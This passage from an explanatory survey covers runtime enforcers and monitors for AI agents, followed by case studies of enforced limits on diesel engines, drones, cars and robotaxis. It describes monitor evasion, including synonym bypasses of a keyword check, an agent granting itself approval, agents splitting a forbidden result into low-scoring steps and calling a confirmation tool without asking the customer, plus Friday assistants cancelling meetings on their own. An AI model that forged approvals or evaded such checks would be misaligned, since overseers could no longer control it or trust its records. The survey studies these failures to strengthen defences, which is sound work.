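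The 100% figures show little more than that Agent-C's code works, since it blocks every call that breaks the rules it is scored on. The completion rates are more informative, because a strict enforcer could easily have prevented the agents from finishing anything. Part of the improvement comes from the scoring, which counts a task completed in breach of the policy as a failure, but Agent-C did not stop the agents from working. Its advantage was smaller on the airline tasks, and Qwen3-32B completed fewer of them with Agent-C (35.8%) than with AgentSpec (38.7%). Agent-C also increased that model's time per ordinary task from 333 seconds to 480.

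### FORGE: where the information came from

The rule about Anna works in Agent-C because the invented email tool takes the customer's name as an argument. An ordinary email tool takes an address and free text, and a record of which calls came first doesn't show whose data the text contains.

FORGE, the Datalog monitor from *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, keeps a graph of events for this purpose. An arrow runs from one event to another if the first may have influenced the second. Adapted to the insurer, its rules might read:

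```
Personal(e) :- CustomerRecord(e).
Personal(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Personal(d).
Deny(a)     :- ExternalSend(a), Personal(a), not Consent(a).
```

The first line marks every customer record as personal. The second is recursive and marks anything that depends on something personal, through any number of intermediate steps. The third denies any external email that is marked as personal and lacks consent.

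Now suppose two agents share the work. A claims agent reads Anna's record and sends a summary to a scheduling agent, which emails the garage.

1. The database returns Anna's record (event 1). The first rule marks it as personal.
2. The claims agent sends its summary (event 2). Event 2 depends on event 1, so the second rule marks it too.
3. The scheduling agent proposes the email (event 3). Event 3 depends on event 2, so it is also personal, and the third rule denies it.

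A monitor that watched only the scheduling agent would have found nothing wrong, because that agent never opened a record.

The graph can overstate what a message depends on, because FORGE treats everything a model writes as dependent on everything in its prompt. Once Anna's record is in the claims agent's prompt, the rules above mark all of that agent's later messages as personal, even a question about opening hours. The graph is more precise when several agents work side by side, because an agent that has received nothing from the claims agent can still email anyone.

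How much work this caution prevents depends on the policy. On AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark, the researchers ran two policies in FORGE. One, taken from the FIDES system, forbids any consequential action once the agent's context contains untrusted text. The other checks whether the user asked for the action and where its target came from. They also tested a simpler defence, in which a language model picks a list of permitted tools from the user's request. All of the agents below used GPT-4o and also received repeated reminders of the user's request.

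| Added defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| List of permitted tools | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FORGE, checking each action's request and target | 0.9% | 62.5% |
| FORGE, with the FIDES policy | 0.6% | 33.2% |

The list of permitted tools removed most of the successful attacks and lost about half as many tasks as the better FORGE policy. A company should prefer FORGE here only if it cares a lot about the attacks that the list missed. The 0.9% includes attempts that FORGE blocked but the benchmark still counted. Without those, the rate is 0.2%, and the attacks in that 0.2% worked through the agent's final written reply, which FORGE did not check in this test.

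FORGE did better in customer service. It was tested on 164 airline and retail tasks from τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench, with each of three leading models running every task four times. Success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. The gain was concentrated in tasks where FORGE had blocked an action. Success on the airline tasks in that group rose by 31.1 percentage points, probably because an agent that receives a reason for a refusal can correct its plan before it changes a booking. The result varied by model. GPT-5.2 gained 14.5 points on airline tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 1.5.

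The test across several agents used MALADE, a system of five agents that looks for links between drugs and health problems. Each agent had to register and get approval before it read drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration, and approval from an earlier session did not count. In 15 trials without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised requests; with FORGE, they made none. All 15 answers were correct with and without FORGE. FORGE raised the average trial time from 59 to 67 seconds, mostly because blocked agents had to register and try again.

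FORGE's guarantee depends on an accurate graph. An extra arrow can cause an unnecessary refusal, but a missing one can let Anna's data out. Arrows can go missing if a program starts several tasks at once and one of them sends a message before FORGE has recorded it.

### Checking place, time and meaning separately

Some rules depend on more than the order of calls or the source of a text. Kekatos and colleagues describe an agent that plans medical evacuations for an army and makes four calls:

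1. It requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft.
2. It plans a route across the front line.
3. It amends the cargo list. The cargo field still reads "cargo", but the notes beside it mention ammunition.
4. It sends the aircraft across the line.

Each call is acceptable alone, but together they put ammunition on an aircraft that displays a medical emblem, which is improper use of the emblem. To refuse the fourth call, a monitor needs the aircraft's destination, a record of its marking, and a way to interpret the notes.

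Kekatos and colleagues use a separate check for each. The place check works on a map that includes both terrain and computer systems. Distance over terrain is measured in kilometres, while the distance between two computers is 0 if they belong to the same group of approved recipients and 1 if they belong to different groups. A personal record breaks the rule if it is in a forbidden place or could reach one through an open channel. At the insurer, this check could stop the agent when it tries to open a shared folder to the garage, before any of Anna's data has moved.

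The time check uses temporal logic to look for earlier events, such as an approval within a set period. The meaning check reads markings and free text. Each check *v* returns one of four verdicts, and the monitor takes the worst:

$$v = \max\{v_{\text{place}},\, v_{\text{time}},\, v_{\text{meaning}}\}$$

$$\text{satisfied} \prec \text{presumably satisfied} \prec \text{presumably violated} \prec \text{violated}$$

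"Presumably" means the verdict rests on a guess. If the place and time checks find nothing wrong with an email but its text contains words that suggest medical details, the combined verdict is "presumably violated". The operator chooses in advance whether the monitor blocks such cases or sends them to a person. The monitor first tries each call on a copy of its model of the world, so a refused call leaves the model itself unchanged.

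A rule can also have a condition that activates it. Crossing the front line activates the rule about ammunition, and the other two checks determine whether the aircraft has broken it. The place check must not refuse every crossing, because crossing the line is lawful.

Kekatos and colleagues wrote nine attacks and nine legitimate runs for the evacuation agent and tested different combinations of checks.

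| Checks in use | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one of the three | 78% |
| Any two of the three | 33–56% |
| All three, with doubtful cases sent to a person | 11% |
| All three, with doubtful cases blocked | 0% |
| One call at a time, in the style of AgentSpec | 67% |

The version that checks one call at a time also refused a third of the legitimate runs, while the others refused none. This is good evidence that the three checks catch different things, at least for these attacks. But Kekatos and colleagues designed the attacks to test their own rules, and they note that zero successes in nine is compatible with a true success rate of almost 30%.

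They therefore generated 400 random variations, which brought that upper limit down to 1.8%. The variations came from the same seven types of scenario, so they provide little evidence about new types of attack. They did reveal a bug that made the monitor refuse all 33 legitimate runs of one kind, which the handwritten cases had missed.

The meaning check is the weakest part because it compares text with a fixed list of words. An attacker could get past it by writing "rounds" where the list has "ammunition".

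### What happens after a refusal

A monitor that blocks every bad plan is of little use if the agent then gives up. Kekatos and colleagues tested this in a closed loop, where the planner receives each refusal and can try again. The planner was a fixed program that tried to evacuate a casualty and deliver the medical record as fast as possible, with no information about the rules on sharing records. The 400 simulated missions varied in whether the fastest hospital was allowed to have the record, whether any permitted hospital was within reach, whether approval already existed, and whether the record held protected data.

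| Result | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Missions with a violation | 77.0% | 0% |
| Missions that delivered the record | 100% | 85.0% |

In 308 missions, the monitor refused at least one call. The planner still found a compliant way to deliver the record in 80.5% of these, usually after two extra tool calls. It abandoned the other 60, which was the right outcome because no permitted hospital was within reach and the only way to deliver the record was to break the rule.

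The 80.5% figure shows that a good alternative can remain after a refusal, but a real agent may recover less often. The researchers programmed the planner to respond well to refusals, so that it tried another hospital when the place was wrong and sought approval when approval was missing. How often it recovered also depended on how many missions they generated without a permitted hospital.

A smaller test used a language model, Llama 3.2 3B, as the planner. Given malicious instructions, the model broke the rule in six of 12 runs without the monitor and in none of 12 with it. However, the monitor interfered a lot with legitimate work, refusing an average of 4.6 calls per run when there was no attack.

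### Missing tools and forged approvals

The most useful results from Kekatos and colleagues are probably the failures they found in their own system. The rules were correct, but they did not apply to every tool that could break them. The tools that created records, copied them and wrote summaries could all put a record somewhere without the system checking the location. An agent that could not send a record to a forbidden computer could copy it there instead. It could also open a channel before any protected record existed, then create the record.

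The researchers fixed this and added a test that tries to put a record somewhere forbidden, using each tool that can place records, and checks that the monitor refuses. Any company with a similar enforcer should run such a test whenever it adds a tool. At the insurer, a new tool for writing summaries could reopen the route to the garage even if nobody changed a rule.

The agent could also forge its own approval. It had access to the tool that grants permission to release a record, so it granted itself permission, and the time check accepted it. The place check still blocked the release, which is a good reason to have more than one check. The monitor now records who issued each approval and ignores those from the agent.

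Agent-C may have a similar weakness. For tasks that need a customer's agreement, Kamath and colleagues gave the agent a tool called `action_confirmed`, which records the agreement in the trace. If the model calls this tool without asking the customer, the trace satisfies a rule that requires agreement even though the customer never agreed. A safer design would have the customer confirm by pressing a button that the agent cannot press.

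### A probability in place of a yes or no

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, subtitled *Policies on Paths*, proposes a general definition that could cover all of these rules. It treats a policy *j* as a function:

$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \;\rightarrow\; [0, 1]$$

Here *A* is the agent, *P*ᵢ the path of steps it has completed, *s*\* the step it proposes, and Σ a set of facts shared across all the organisation's agents. The function returns the probability that the proposed step would violate the policy. It must be deterministic so that an auditor who later enters the same inputs gets the same result.

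Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent and the type of step. An instruction in a prompt isn't a policy in this sense, because it evaluates nothing. The shared facts matter for rules such as the barrier between a bank's advisers and its traders. An adviser's agent that has read about a secret deal must not pass the information to a trader's agent, and an enforcer can't detect a violation from either agent's path alone.

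One of the example policies divides the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has touched by the maximum on the scale, whenever the agent tries to send something outside. If Anna's record has a sensitivity of 3 out of 5, the email scores 0.6. The enforcer then combines the scores of all its policies:

$$v_i = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j)$$

If a second policy gives the email a score of 0.2, the combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68. The organisation decides which scores allow a step, which pause it so that a person can intervene or the agent can receive a hint, and which block it.

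This formula is correct only if the policies' risks are independent. Two policies that are both triggered by Anna's data would count the same risk twice. Ten policies that each give a score of 0.1 produce a combined score of 0.65, which could block a step that no single policy rates as risky. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* acknowledges that small scores add up in this way, and that an agent that can see its own scores could learn to reach a forbidden result through steps that each score low.

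Another problem is that the framework measures an organisation's overall risk by adding up only the score of the last step in each task. Suppose the enforcer allows the email to the garage with a score of 0.6, and the agent then saves a note in the company's own files. The note scores zero under the sensitivity policy because it sends nothing outside, so the total leaves out the leak. Using the highest score in each task would avoid this.

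The proposal has not been tested in experiments. Two of its authors belong to Kyvvu, a company that is developing an enforcer of this kind. Kyvvu's scores currently indicate how serious a concern is, not how likely a violation is. Turning them into probabilities would require many past runs in which people had marked the violations. Until then, a threshold of 0.6 is a matter of judgement, and a yes-or-no rule about consent would be easier to defend to Anna.

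### Predicting a violation before it happens

*ProbGuard* (Poskitt, 2025) uses past behaviour to learn a Markov chain, a model of states and the probability of moving from each state to the next. While the agent runs, ProbGuard calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state onwards, and intervenes if this falls below a threshold the user has set.

Suppose the insurer's past runs show that half of the agents that read a record go on to write a summary, and that a fifth of those that write a summary email it out without consent. All other runs end safely. An agent that has written a summary then has a 0.8 chance of staying safe, and one that has only read the record has

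$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.9$$

With a threshold of 0.85, ProbGuard would intervene as soon as the agent wrote a summary, one step before the email. But four out of five of the agents it interrupted would have done nothing wrong. With a threshold of 0.95, it would intervene when the agent read the record, and nine out of ten of those interventions would be unnecessary.

In driving tests, ProbGuard warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead at a threshold that caused no false alarms, and up to 38.66 seconds ahead at stricter thresholds. Typical warnings may be much shorter. Prediction makes more sense for a car, which needs time to brake, than for an email, which an enforcer can stop just as well at the last moment. ProbGuard's estimate also depends on the past runs being representative, and a new kind of attack would not appear in them.

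### Perfect scores and small test sets

If violations occur independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a rough upper limit on the violation rate that a perfect score can rule out:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

FORGE prevented every leak in a test with five attacks per policy, but the true leak rate could still be up to 45%. For Agent-C's 17 hostile retail cases, the limit is 16%. If their conditions hold, the proofs behind both systems justify more confidence than these tests do that the rules are enforced as written. The proofs don't show that the rules cover everything the company cares about, and the small number of cases matters a great deal for that question. More cases would help only if they resembled what the agent will meet in use.

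The papers on Agent-C, FORGE and the multi-aspect monitor report no reproduction of their main results by another team, and *Policies on Paths* has no results to reproduce. Kekatos and colleagues did run their time rules through an unmodified copy of MonPoly, an existing monitoring program, which found violations at exactly the same six points as their own code. This is a useful check on the code, but they chose the test cases themselves and say they have not tried attacks from outside collections.

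Two separate teams found that blocking an agent's forbidden calls can help it complete more tasks. Kamath and colleagues found this with Agent-C, and FORGE reports the same result with different models on a related benchmark. In both cases, the agent received feedback on its failed attempts and could try again.

Kamath and colleagues' evaluation of AgentSpec is the closest thing to an outside test of an enforcer. In its designers' own tests, AgentSpec had prevented every household hazard and every driving violation. When Kamath and colleagues wrote rules for it and ran it on τ-bench's ordinary tasks, between 65% and 86% of runs followed the policy. They were comparing it with their own system and may not have written the best possible rules for it. Still, the drop is large enough that a company should test any of these enforcers on its own tasks before relying on a perfect score.

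## What happened when legal and environmental limits were built into machines in public use?

A laboratory test lasts hours or days, and nobody in it depends on the machine for their work. When a manufacturer builds a limit into a machine that the public uses, the limit also has to keep working despite worn sensors, angry owners and changes of government. Most of the machines with a long record of such limits are not autonomous agents. A diesel engine doesn't choose its actions, and a speed limiter only holds back a car that a person is driving. These machines show how enforced limits fare in public use, but not how an agent reasons about them. California's driverless cars, however, are agents in the full sense.

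### Diesel engines that lose power

Nearly all diesel trucks built for US roads since 2010 use selective catalytic reduction to clean their exhaust. The system sprays diesel exhaust fluid, which contains urea, into the exhaust, where a catalyst uses it to break down nitrogen oxides. These gases can trigger asthma attacks and help form smog.

The engine still runs when the fluid is gone, so a driver can save money by not refilling the tank. NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule* (2026), which the Natural Resources Defense Council submitted with seven other environmental groups, put the price at $3.50 a gallon, with each gallon treating about 50 gallons of diesel. Going without the fluid would save $1,050 a year on a truck that burns 15,000 gallons of diesel. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) foresaw the problem in 2001 and discouraged manufacturers from using this technology, but they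 chose it anyway. From 2007 the EPA issued guidance on making sure drivers kept the tank full.

Most manufacturers responded with a power limit, called a derate. The engine's controller enforces it, using sensors that measure the amount and quality of the remaining fluid and check for signs of tampering. According to the California Air Resources Board (CARB, 2020), the driver first gets a warning, then the truck loses performance, and finally the controller immobilises it. The driver cannot override the limit and has to refill the tank or repair the fault. On many trucks, the top speed fell to 5 miles per hour within four hours.

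This works well if the sensors are right, but they often aren't. In 2021 a sensor error caused failures across all vehicle and engine brands and led to an industry-wide recall. In a Californian survey that NRDC cites, failed sensors caused 37% of the power cuts. Those drivers had enough good fluid and had not tampered with anything, yet their vehicles could slow to 5 miles per hour on a highway. Farmers had it worse, since a tractor could drop to idling within four hours, in the middle of a harvest. FreightWaves reported in *DEF sensors no longer required on trucks, other diesel equipment* that the US Small Business Administration estimates faulty sensors cost farmers $4.4 billion a year. This estimate deserves some caution because the EPA uses it to defend its own policy.

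### How the EPA loosened the limit

In August 2025 the EPA urged manufacturers to update the software of existing engines so that power falls more slowly. EPA's *Diesel Exhaust Fluid (DEF) Guidance* (2025) gives these steps, counted in hours of operation after a fault. (Torque is the engine's turning force.)

| Vehicle | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy truck | 5 mph after 4 hours | 15% less torque after 10 hours, 30% less after 80, then 25 mph after 160 |
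| Coach | 5 mph after 4 hours | 10% less torque after 40 hours, then 50 mph after 200 |
| Pickup or car | 5 mph after 4 hours | 45 mph after 80 hours |
| Tractor or other off-road machine | Idling only after 4 hours | 25% less torque after 36 hours, 50% less after 100 |

The road vehicles also have mileage limits, such as 650 miles for a heavy truck's first step. A trucker who drives 40 hours a week at an average of 50 miles per hour now has four weeks before the truck slows to 25 miles per hour. Farmers can override the limits briefly, because most off-road machines can restart at full power three times, for up to 30 minutes each time.

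The change is voluntary, and EPA (2025) told manufacturers in a letter that they could keep their existing limits. By July 2026, manufacturers had made the new software available for over a million engines, according to an EPA (2026) timeline. That figure doesn't show how many owners had installed it.

In March 2026 the EPA told manufacturers that they could remove the sensor that measures fluid quality and rely on one that measures nitrogen oxides in the exhaust. This is a good idea in principle, because the rule exists to limit nitrogen oxides and a driver who fills the tank with water can't hide the result in the exhaust. But nitrogen oxide sensors can fail too, and the controller can't use a failed one to check whether the exhaust is clean.

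In July 2026 the EPA proposed to abolish the power limit for new engines and replace it with warnings. According to DieselNet's *US EPA proposes to relax 2027 emission requirements for heavy-duty engines* (2026), a 90-second sound would start three hours before the tank is empty, or when it is 2.5% full. It would repeat 30 and 60 minutes after the tank runs dry, then every hour. A driver could ignore the sound and keep driving indefinitely.

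The proposal had not become law by mid-November. In *What fleets need to know about EPA's proposed 2027 NOx rule changes*, Clark (2026) described truck fleets as still waiting for the final rule. Until the EPA adopts it, a 2023 rule applies to engines from model year 2027. That rule keeps a gentler version of the original power limit, with a final speed of 25 miles per hour. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the count of non-idle engine hours does not reset when the driver restarts the engine.

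### Would warnings be enough?

The EPA argues that false alarms frustrate drivers and that frustrated drivers disable the whole exhaust system, so warnings might reduce tampering. The agency cites two studies of seatbelt reminders as support. NRDC objects that a seatbelt is free and protects the person who wears it, whereas exhaust fluid costs money and mostly protects other people. The EPA acknowledges these differences and says it cannot project whether emissions would rise or fall.

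Without treatment, an engine emits roughly 3 to 4 grams of nitrogen oxides per horsepower-hour, a unit of work. That is 15 to 20 times the 0.2-gram limit for a 2026 engine and around 100 times the 0.035-gram limit for most driving in a 2027 engine. Californian tests of trucks with missing or bad fluid found a smaller rise, to between six and ten times the normal level. At those rates, a truck that drove for four weeks without fluid would emit as much as it normally does in 24 to 40 weeks.

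NRDC and its partners calculated that if 2% of heavy vehicles ran without fluid, the extra pollution would cause between 16,200 and 37,300 premature deaths by 2055. The 2% is an assumption, though not an extreme one. CARB's *Comments of the California Air Resources Board* (2026) put the harm in California at 4,000 premature deaths and $66 billion by 2050, but this covers three parts of the proposal, not only the power limit. NRDC and CARB both oppose the proposal. The EPA claims it would save $12 billion, largely from shorter warranties on emissions equipment.

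Sensors and wiring fail with age. If manufacturers no longer have to cover those failures under warranty, they have less reason to build parts that last, and drivers will probably see more false alarms.

Softening the old limit was reasonable, because a trucker with a broken sensor needs time to reach a workshop. Abolishing it is much harder to justify. An empty tank is easy to detect and cheap to fix, so the EPA could keep the power limit for empty tanks and use warnings where a sensor may be at fault. Drivers also haven't yet experienced the gentler 2023 rule, which was meant to reduce false alarms.

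Other enforcement has weakened at the same time. In January 2026 the US Department of Justice announced that it would no longer seek criminal charges for tampering, according to Land Line's *EPA doubles down on DEF overhaul, demands data from manufacturers*. Tampering can still lead to civil fines, but only if someone detects it.

The July proposal would also let manufacturers sell new engines that exceed the 2027 limit if they pay a penalty of up to about $6,800 for each heavy engine. Under the existing formula, the penalty rises each year, and it rises faster if a manufacturer relies on it heavily. If a manufacturer paid it on half of its engines in a class every year, the penalty would be over $35,000 per engine by the fourth year, about 5.2 times as high as at the start. The EPA has asked whether to slow this increase. CARB calls the arrangement a "pay-to-pollute scheme". Without a steep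 increase, a manufacturer could well treat the penalty as an ordinary cost.

### A phone that checks the exhaust

The power limit guards against drivers who neglect the exhaust system, but manufacturers can cheat too. *Facets of Software Doping* (2018) explains that Volkswagen's software worked as expected only in or very close to laboratory test conditions. On the road, the cars polluted far more. European regulators have since added Real Driving Emissions tests, which take place on public roads. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) describes a phone app, LolaDrives, that lets anyone run low-cost versions of these tests.

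The app runs a monitor called RTLola. While a volunteer drives, the car sends readings to the phone, and RTLola updates its calculations with each new reading. In simplified form, the emissions calculation adds up the mass of nitrogen oxides and divides it by the distance:

$$e = \frac{\sum_i \dot m_i\,\Delta t}{\sum_i v_i\,\Delta t}$$

Here ṁ is the mass emitted per second, *v* is the speed and Δ*t* is the time between readings. If a car emits 2.4 grams over 12 kilometres, the result is 200 milligrams per kilometre. The European laboratory limit for a recent diesel car is 80.

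A result counts only if the drive was a valid test. The European Commission's rules cover the route and driving style, so that nobody can get a good result by driving very slowly or a bad one by racing. *RTLola on Board* (2021) explains that the app reports during the drive which requirements the driver has met and which still need attention. For example, the rules require at least 16 kilometres of motorway driving and a total time of at most two hours. A driver who has covered only 10 kilometres of motorway after 100 minutes can still finish, because the other six take under four minutes at 100 kilometres per hour. If the driver has still covered only 10 kilometres after 118 minutes, too little time remains, and the monitor can declare the test invalid.

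LolaDrives monitors a car's emissions but can't reduce them, and the driver can ignore it or switch it off. It is useful because it lets someone other than the manufacturer collect evidence. However, it depends on readings from the car's own electronics, which a manufacturer willing to cheat could also falsify. The work on RTLola shows that a phone can apply the official rules during a drive, but not how many cars break them.

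Some plug-in hybrids switch to their electric motor when satellite positioning shows that they have entered a low-emission zone. The city sets the zone's boundaries, but the manufacturer chooses whether to include this feature, and the driver can usually turn it off. It also works only while the battery has charge, so a car that arrives with an empty battery will burn petrol in the zone.

### Drones that stopped blocking their pilots

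DJI, a Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, used to build no-fly zones into its software. Near a major airport, a drone could not take off inside the zone, and a drone flying toward the zone would stop at its edge. Pilots with permission could ask DJI to unlock some zones. US law did not require DJI to set these limits.

In January 2025 DJI replaced the blocks in the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss, as it had already done in much of Europe. It also redrew the zones to match official maps. DJI argued that the law holds the pilot responsible for a flight, and that waiting for an unlock had delayed legitimate work, including rescues.

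Both points have some merit. A fire brigade that needs a drone near an airport should not have to wait for a company to approve the flight. But a block helps careless pilots most, and they are also the most likely to dismiss a warning unread. DJI could have kept the block around runways and given emergency services a permanent way to override it.

Four days before the US change, a small DJI drone hit a firefighting aircraft over the Los Angeles wildfires and damaged its wing. The old blocks were still in operation, so the collision shows that they did not keep drones away from every emergency. It isn't evidence that warnings are worse than blocks. A drone can easily store a permanent zone around an airport, but it has to receive a temporary zone around a fire on the day.

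### Speed assistance that a driver can override

Since July 2024, every new car sold in the European Union has had to include intelligent speed assistance. A camera reads the road signs, often with help from a digital map, and the system responds if the driver exceeds the limit. EU law lets the manufacturer choose whether the response is a sound, a vibration, an accelerator pedal that pushes back, or a gentle reduction in power.

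The driver can always override the system by pressing the accelerator harder, or switch it off until the next time the car starts. A person rushing someone to hospital can still speed, which answers one of the main objections to perfect enforcement, but so can a person who is just late.

The override also limits the damage when the system is wrong. Suppose a car is on a motorway and its camera reads a 50 km/h sign meant for a slip road. A limiter that nobody could override might slow the car to 50 in fast traffic, which would be dangerous. With speed assistance, the driver hears a beep or feels the pedal push back, and can keep driving at the same speed.

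The system does not guarantee that drivers will obey the speed limit. How much it reduces speeding depends on how many drivers leave it on and respond to it. Most cars on European roads are older than the requirement, so accident statistics won't show much about its effect for years.

### California's driverless cars

In 2025, police in San Bruno, California, watched a driverless car operated by the robotaxi company Waymo make an illegal U-turn. They couldn't issue a ticket because state law allowed traffic citations only for human drivers.

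California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has since closed this gap under a law passed in 2024. From 1 July 2026, police can send the manufacturer a "notice of AV noncompliance" when its car breaks a traffic law. The manufacturer is responsible for correcting the car's behaviour, according to a DMV spokesperson quoted in *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The DMV then reviews the incident. If the manufacturer can't fix the problem, the DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke its permit (Jacobs, *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*).

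A notice doesn't stop a car at the moment of the violation, so it is closer to a sanction than to run-time enforcement. But it has an advantage over fining a human driver, which changes one person's behaviour at most, because a software fix can correct every car in the fleet.

The rules for emergencies require companies to answer calls from police, firefighters and other emergency officials within 30 seconds, and to be able to move their cars out of a designated emergency area within two minutes of an instruction. Companies can also face penalties if a car drives through an active emergency zone, according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*. San Francisco's fire department had complained repeatedly about driverless cars in such zones.

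The instruction in effect adds a new policy while the cars are running. An official defines the area, the company passes the order to its fleet, and each car has to leave the area or keep out. No passenger or driver needs to agree. But a car at 25 miles per hour covers more than 0.8 miles in two minutes, so it could drive straight through the scene of a fire before the deadline.

Leaving is also harder for a car than stopping. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stalled and blocked intersections. A self-driving car in doubt usually stops, but the rule is meant to prevent cars from stopping in the path of a fire engine. A blackout might also disrupt the connection that carries the order, so each car should be able to recognise an emergency scene itself.

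On 17 November 2026, less than five months after these rules took effect, the DMV took the much stronger step of barring Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The order followed incidents in which robotaxis drove through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In a statement included in KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026), Waymo linked the order to encounters on Highway 101.

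The ban shows that a regulator can withdraw a whole fleet from one kind of road in a day. The DMV acted in response to the construction-zone incidents, so the ban is not evidence that the new notices work. Construction zones are difficult for any enforcer that relies on a stored map, because the lanes and the speed limit may have changed overnight.

### Why some limits lasted

| Limit | Who wrote it | What happens at the boundary | Human override | Position in late 2026 |
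|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel power limit | EPA, with manufacturers designing the details | The engine loses power | None, apart from brief restarts off-road | Softened in 2025, with abolition proposed for new engines |
| RTLola emissions check | European Commission wrote the test rules | The phone reports a result | The driver can ignore it | Available as a research tool |
| Electric drive in low-emission zones | Cities draw the zones, manufacturers add the switch | The car changes to its electric motor | Usually | Optional |
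| DJI no-fly zones | DJI | Formerly a block, now a warning | Yes, since the change | Blocks withdrawn in the United States and much of Europe |
| EU speed assistance | European Union | The car warns the driver or resists | Yes | Required in new cars |
| California emergency orders | California DMV | The company moves its cars away | Nobody in the car | In force since July 2026 |

People fought hardest against limits that stopped them when they had done nothing wrong. A false power cut could make a farmer lose a day's harvest, and a DJI block could ground a rescue team that had the right to fly. A false warning from speed assistance only irritates a driver for a moment. This probably helps explain why speed assistance has lasted, although it does much less to prevent violations.

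It also matters whether the people a limit protects know that they benefit. Truckers and farmers know exactly what it costs them when an engine cuts its power. The people who breathe cleaner air as a result don't know they have benefited, so they seldom write to the EPA to defend the limit. In California, by contrast, a fire crew stuck behind a robotaxi can name the car, the street and the delay, and the pressure there has been for stricter rules.

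DJI's blocks also had weak legal support. Regulators had never required them and the law held the pilot responsible, so DJI, which received the complaints, had little reason to keep them. The government did back the diesel limit, but that backing can change with the administration. The EPA presents its proposal as a correction of "Biden-era" rules, so it is hard to tell how much of the proposal is due to faulty sensors and how much to politics.

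Better data would help with the diesel dispute, especially data on the share of power cuts in recent engines that are caused by faulty parts. The Californian survey behind the 37% figure predates the 2023 rule. In February 2026 the EPA demanded failure and warranty data from the 14 largest manufacturers. It has cited the data to support its proposal, but NRDC complained in August that the EPA had not published them.

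## How does enforcement determine what an agent may do on its own?

Regulators and manufacturers took years to revise the limits on diesel engines and drones, but an operator may need to change an agent's limits within minutes. Jeffrey Bradshaw and his colleagues designed KAoS, a set of software services for managing teams of programs and robots, with this need in mind. KAoS uses explicit policies to limit what each agent may do, and people can add or remove these policies while the agent works.

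### What an agent can, may and must do

Feltovich, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Social Order and Adaptability in Animal and Human Cultures*, distinguish between what an agent can do, what it may do and what it must do. What it can do depends on its knowledge and skills, and on resources such as battery charge. What it may do depends on authorisation policies, which permit or forbid actions. An action is available to the agent only if it passes both tests:

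$$\text{available} = \text{possible} \cap \text{permitted}$$

The delivery drone is able to land in the schoolyard but is not permitted to. It is permitted to deliver to a village 25 kilometres away, but its battery lasts for only 20 kilometres, so neither action is available. If the operator permits a landing in the schoolyard, that action becomes available at once, but permission would not let the drone reach the village.

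Obligation policies require the agent to do certain things, which affects what else it can do, because meeting an obligation takes resources. If the drone must keep 30% of its battery in reserve, it can fly 14 kilometres instead of 20. With a 10% reserve, it can fly 18 kilometres.

Feltovich and colleagues list four ways to give an agent more room to act:

- Remove an obstacle in its surroundings. Taking down a crane might open a new route for the drone.
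- Give it more permissions.
- Give it help, such as a second drone to share a heavy load.
- Relax its obligations, as with the battery reserve.

Giving an agent more freedom isn't always better, because a planner with more options needs more time to compare them. Feltovich and colleagues also recommend that an agent's permissions not exceed what it can probably achieve. For example, a drone permitted to fly in a gale might take off and then have to land somewhere worse than where it started.

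Some policies restrict how an agent acts without restricting what it can achieve. In one example, a softball-sized flying robot that NASA was developing to help astronauts must signal for a few seconds before it moves more than a set distance. The rule makes each trip slightly slower, but the robot can still go anywhere.

KAoS enforces policies separately from the agent's planning, and the agent doesn't have to consent to them or have information about them. This lets an operator govern agents that other people wrote, including badly written ones. Feltovich and colleagues explain the design well and describe the tests they hoped to run, but they provide little evidence of how KAoS performed.

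### When to ask, and how long to wait

A policy can also reserve a decision for a person, but that person may be asleep or out of range when the decision is needed. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes a test of this problem at the University of Southern California. From June to December 2000, ten people in a research group used software assistants called Fridays, which ran around the clock. A Friday could reschedule its user's meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give a presentation.

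The first version learned from each user's past choices when to ask and when to act alone. If it asked and got no reply, it waited indefinitely, while the user's colleagues sat in a meeting room. The researchers then added a time limit of five minutes, after which Friday made the decision itself. This caused new problems:

- One Friday wrongly cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from a few examples.
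- Another cancelled the group's weekly meeting when the user didn't reply in time.
- A third delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- A fourth volunteered its user for a presentation that he didn't want to give.

The time limit had forced some Fridays to make decisions they were bad at. Scerri and colleagues replaced it with transfer-of-control strategies. In the strategy H(5)A, the human has five minutes to decide before the agent does. Strategies can be longer, and can include a step D that allows more time, such as postponing the meeting. In HDHA, the agent asks the human, postpones the meeting, asks again and then decides for itself.

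To choose a strategy, the agent compares their expected values. For "ask, wait until time *T*, then act", the value is

$$EU = \int_0^T P(t)\,\big(Q_H - W(t)\big)\,dt \;+\; \Big(1 - \int_0^T P(t)\,dt\Big)\big(Q_A - W(T)\big)$$

Here *P*(*t*) is the probability density of a reply at time *t*, *Q*ₕ and *Q*ₐ are the expected quality of the human's decision and the agent's, and *W*(*t*) is the loss from waiting until *t*. The first term covers cases where the human replies in time, and the second covers the rest.

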